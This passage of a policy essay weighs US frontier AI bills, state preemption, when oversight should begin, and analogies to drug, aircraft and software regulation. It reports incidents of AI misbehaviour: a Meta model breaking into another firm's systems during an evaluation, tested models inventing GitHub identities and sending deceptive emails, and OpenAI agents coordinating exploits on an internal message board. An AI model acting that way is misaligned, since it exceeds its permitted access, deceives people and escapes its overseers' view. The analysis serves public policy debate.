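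In the Office of Representative Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Weeks earlier, in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had judged that the previous draft would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. The sponsors then narrowed that part. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI audits, still wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Commerce would have 180 days to write the main rules, so overriding state laws too early could leave developers with fewer duties for half a year than they have now.

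People who agree about testing can disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. The twenty groups want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. A senator could therefore favour compulsory audits but vote against a bill that contains them because of how it treats state laws.

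| Bill | What it would do | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Compulsory Energy Department tests | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Voluntary standards and testbeds | Reintroduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | With House committees, September 2026 |
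| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency orders by Homeland Security | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

None of these is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. On September 15, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus in Congress and continued opposition to regulation from Trump.

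### Will companies keep volunteering when it costs them?

So far the leading companies have mostly cooperated. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request and delayed Astra on its own initiative. But the request followed the June order to Anthropic, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence of how companies behave when they feel free to refuse. A company loses the most by waiting when a rival is about to launch. Each company then does best if it skips the review while the other waits.

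A company can also stay in a voluntary scheme but limit what others learn from it. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in September that his organisation had investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. Johnson reported that METR could publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but that nondisclosure agreements restricted what it could say about the rest. Companies seem more likely to limit disclosure quietly than to leave a scheme openly, and such limits are harder for outsiders to notice.

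The government could largely settle the question by publishing which models developers had submitted, how long each one waited and what access the developer refused. Publishing this information would not help hackers. If a company delayed a valuable model while its rival launched, skeptics should have more confidence in the voluntary system. A single refusal by a leading developer would be strong evidence against the system, because the model it didn't submit might be the one that most needed testing.

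### Does delay hurt defenders more than attackers?

Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton again on November 17, warning that testing and installing a repair across connected systems can take weeks or months, according to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026). Opponents of delay can cite this warning because defenders need the best tools early, but supporters can also cite it because a dangerous model may be released to the public long before most repairs are in place.

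How far the government should intervene depends on who has to wait for the model. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. Once defenders have the model, they need 10 days to write the repairs, and hospitals need another 60 days to install them. Criminals will get an equally capable model from another source, perhaps a foreign open-weight one, on day 120.

| When defenders get the model | When hospitals finish | Compared with day 120 |
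|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 70 | 50 days early |
| Day 30, after a government review | Day 100 | 20 days early |
| Day 90, as the shelved May draft allowed | Day 160 | 40 days late |

Delaying defenders' access to the model therefore uses up their head start, while delaying its public release extends it. If defenders and the public got the model on the same day and its safeguards failed, criminals could attack unrepaired hospitals for up to 70 days. Releasing it to the public 30 days after defenders got it would reduce that maximum to 40 days.

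This favours giving trusted defenders access at the same time as the government, instead of 30 days later as Executive Order 14409 allows, unless the model is so poorly secured that sharing it at all would be reckless. Real dates would support the argument better than invented ones, and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse could eventually publish them. For each serious flaw that a restricted model finds, it could report when defenders learned of the flaw, when most users had installed the repair and when the first attack came. If attacks regularly came before the repairs, longer head starts would look worthwhile. If other models kept finding the same flaws within days, restricting one model would achieve very little.

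### Can government staff judge a model as well as its developer?

A developer knows how it trained a model and which prompts and tools make it perform best. Government testers can compare models from rival companies, use secret information about real attacks and report a bad result without losing sales. The British institute's work on Zero Energy shows that a public body can build a demanding test, though the American centre has much less money.

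The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers for most of the expertise. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this because specialist firms have more capacity than the government. The government would set the firms' licensing criteria and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no independent market for verification exists yet. It wants the government to do the verification at first and gradually hand it over, while keeping the power to act.

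Even private verification needs a competent public office to license the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives this work to a new under secretary of commerce, a post it creates in a single line of its definitions. That official would also have to write rules within 180 days and receive reports from every frontier developer. Cantwell would rely more on existing staff. At a hearing on AI and telecommunications, she said that the national laboratories and federal experts in cyber, biological and nuclear security should lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

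Outside testers can cause accidents too. Nolan reported that a mistake by the testing company Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a cyber evaluation, and that the model then broke into another firm's systems. In the British institute's own tests, models took 19 unsanctioned actions, including inventing GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards.

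A direct comparison would be more useful than further argument about credentials. The developer, a government team and a private verifier could each test the same unreleased model with the same budget, without seeing one another's results. After release, researchers could check which team had found the abilities and weaknesses that turned out to matter. California may also provide some evidence. A new state law will have officials designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

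### When should oversight begin?

A review just before release is easier to run than one during training, when the model changes constantly. Inspectors working during training would need long access to a company's most valuable secrets, and most of the versions they examined would never be released.

But problems can start well before a model's release. OpenAI's researchers traced the origins of the Hugging Face breach to early May, about two months before it happened, Nolan reported, based on an account of their conference talk. Agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. This grew into a kind of message board, where they shared partial exploits and handed out work. A review just before release would have missed this stage.

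Painter told Congress that companies now rely more on AI systems than on human supervisors to monitor their agents. They run so many agents that they have little choice. But an inspector who examined only the finished model would not learn whether that monitoring worked.

It is probably better to regulate how developers contain and monitor their models, without testing every version. The FRONTIER Act would do some of this. Large developers would have to cover decisions about internal use in their frameworks and report catastrophic risks arising from that use. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another essay on LessWrong, points out that a loss of control would be reportable under the bill even if it harmed nobody. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal might then have been reportable in the United States once OpenAI discovered it.

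The tens of thousands of cases in the senators' letter could help decide how far this oversight should go. Investigators would have to sort them by severity and by whether they happened in training, in internal use or after release. If nearly all the serious ones involved released products, a launch review would be enough. The best-known cases so far suggest that it would not be, though the public has heard mainly about incidents that the companies chose to investigate and disclose.

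### Drugs, aircraft and software

Supporters of preclearance often compare models with medicines. A drug company tests a new product on people, usually in three stages, and the Food and Drug Administration then decides whether the company may sell it. The agency aims to finish a standard review in about ten months. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as the British institute estimated in February, it would more than quadruple during such a review, and the model would be out of date before anyone could buy it.

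Drugs and AI models differ in more than speed. An approved pill contains the same compound next year, but a developer can retrain a model, and a user can give it new tools. Attackers also study a model's safeguards to find ways around them, while diseases don't deliberately evade treatment. Finally, the main risk of a drug falls on the patient, who can weigh it with a doctor, whereas a model may attack the network of a hospital that never agreed to the risk. This last difference weakens the comparison but strengthens the case for public oversight.

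Aircraft regulation is a closer parallel in one respect, because manufacturers know far more about their planes than the regulator does. The Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. It had delegated much of this work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Relying on experts from the company under review can be dangerous, so the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, whom developers would hire, need strong protection for their independence.

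Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX around the world, which shows the value of a power to halt. They could ground it because every plane has a known owner and has to land. A developer can shut down a closed model just as thoroughly, but nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight one. Aircraft engineers can also trace most failures to a part or a procedure, while AI developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved.

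Software makers usually release first and repair flaws as researchers report them. This approach suits jailbreaks and hijacking fairly well, at least for closed models, because the developer can protect every customer at once by adding a filter on its own servers. If most newly reported attacks stopped working within days, they would be little reason to delay a release.

The software approach works much less well for hacking ability. That ability comes largely from the same programming skill that customers pay for, so a developer can't remove it with a small repair, as it could a bug in one part of a program. And when a model finds a flaw in hospital software, somebody else has to write the fix and thousands of hospitals have to install it.
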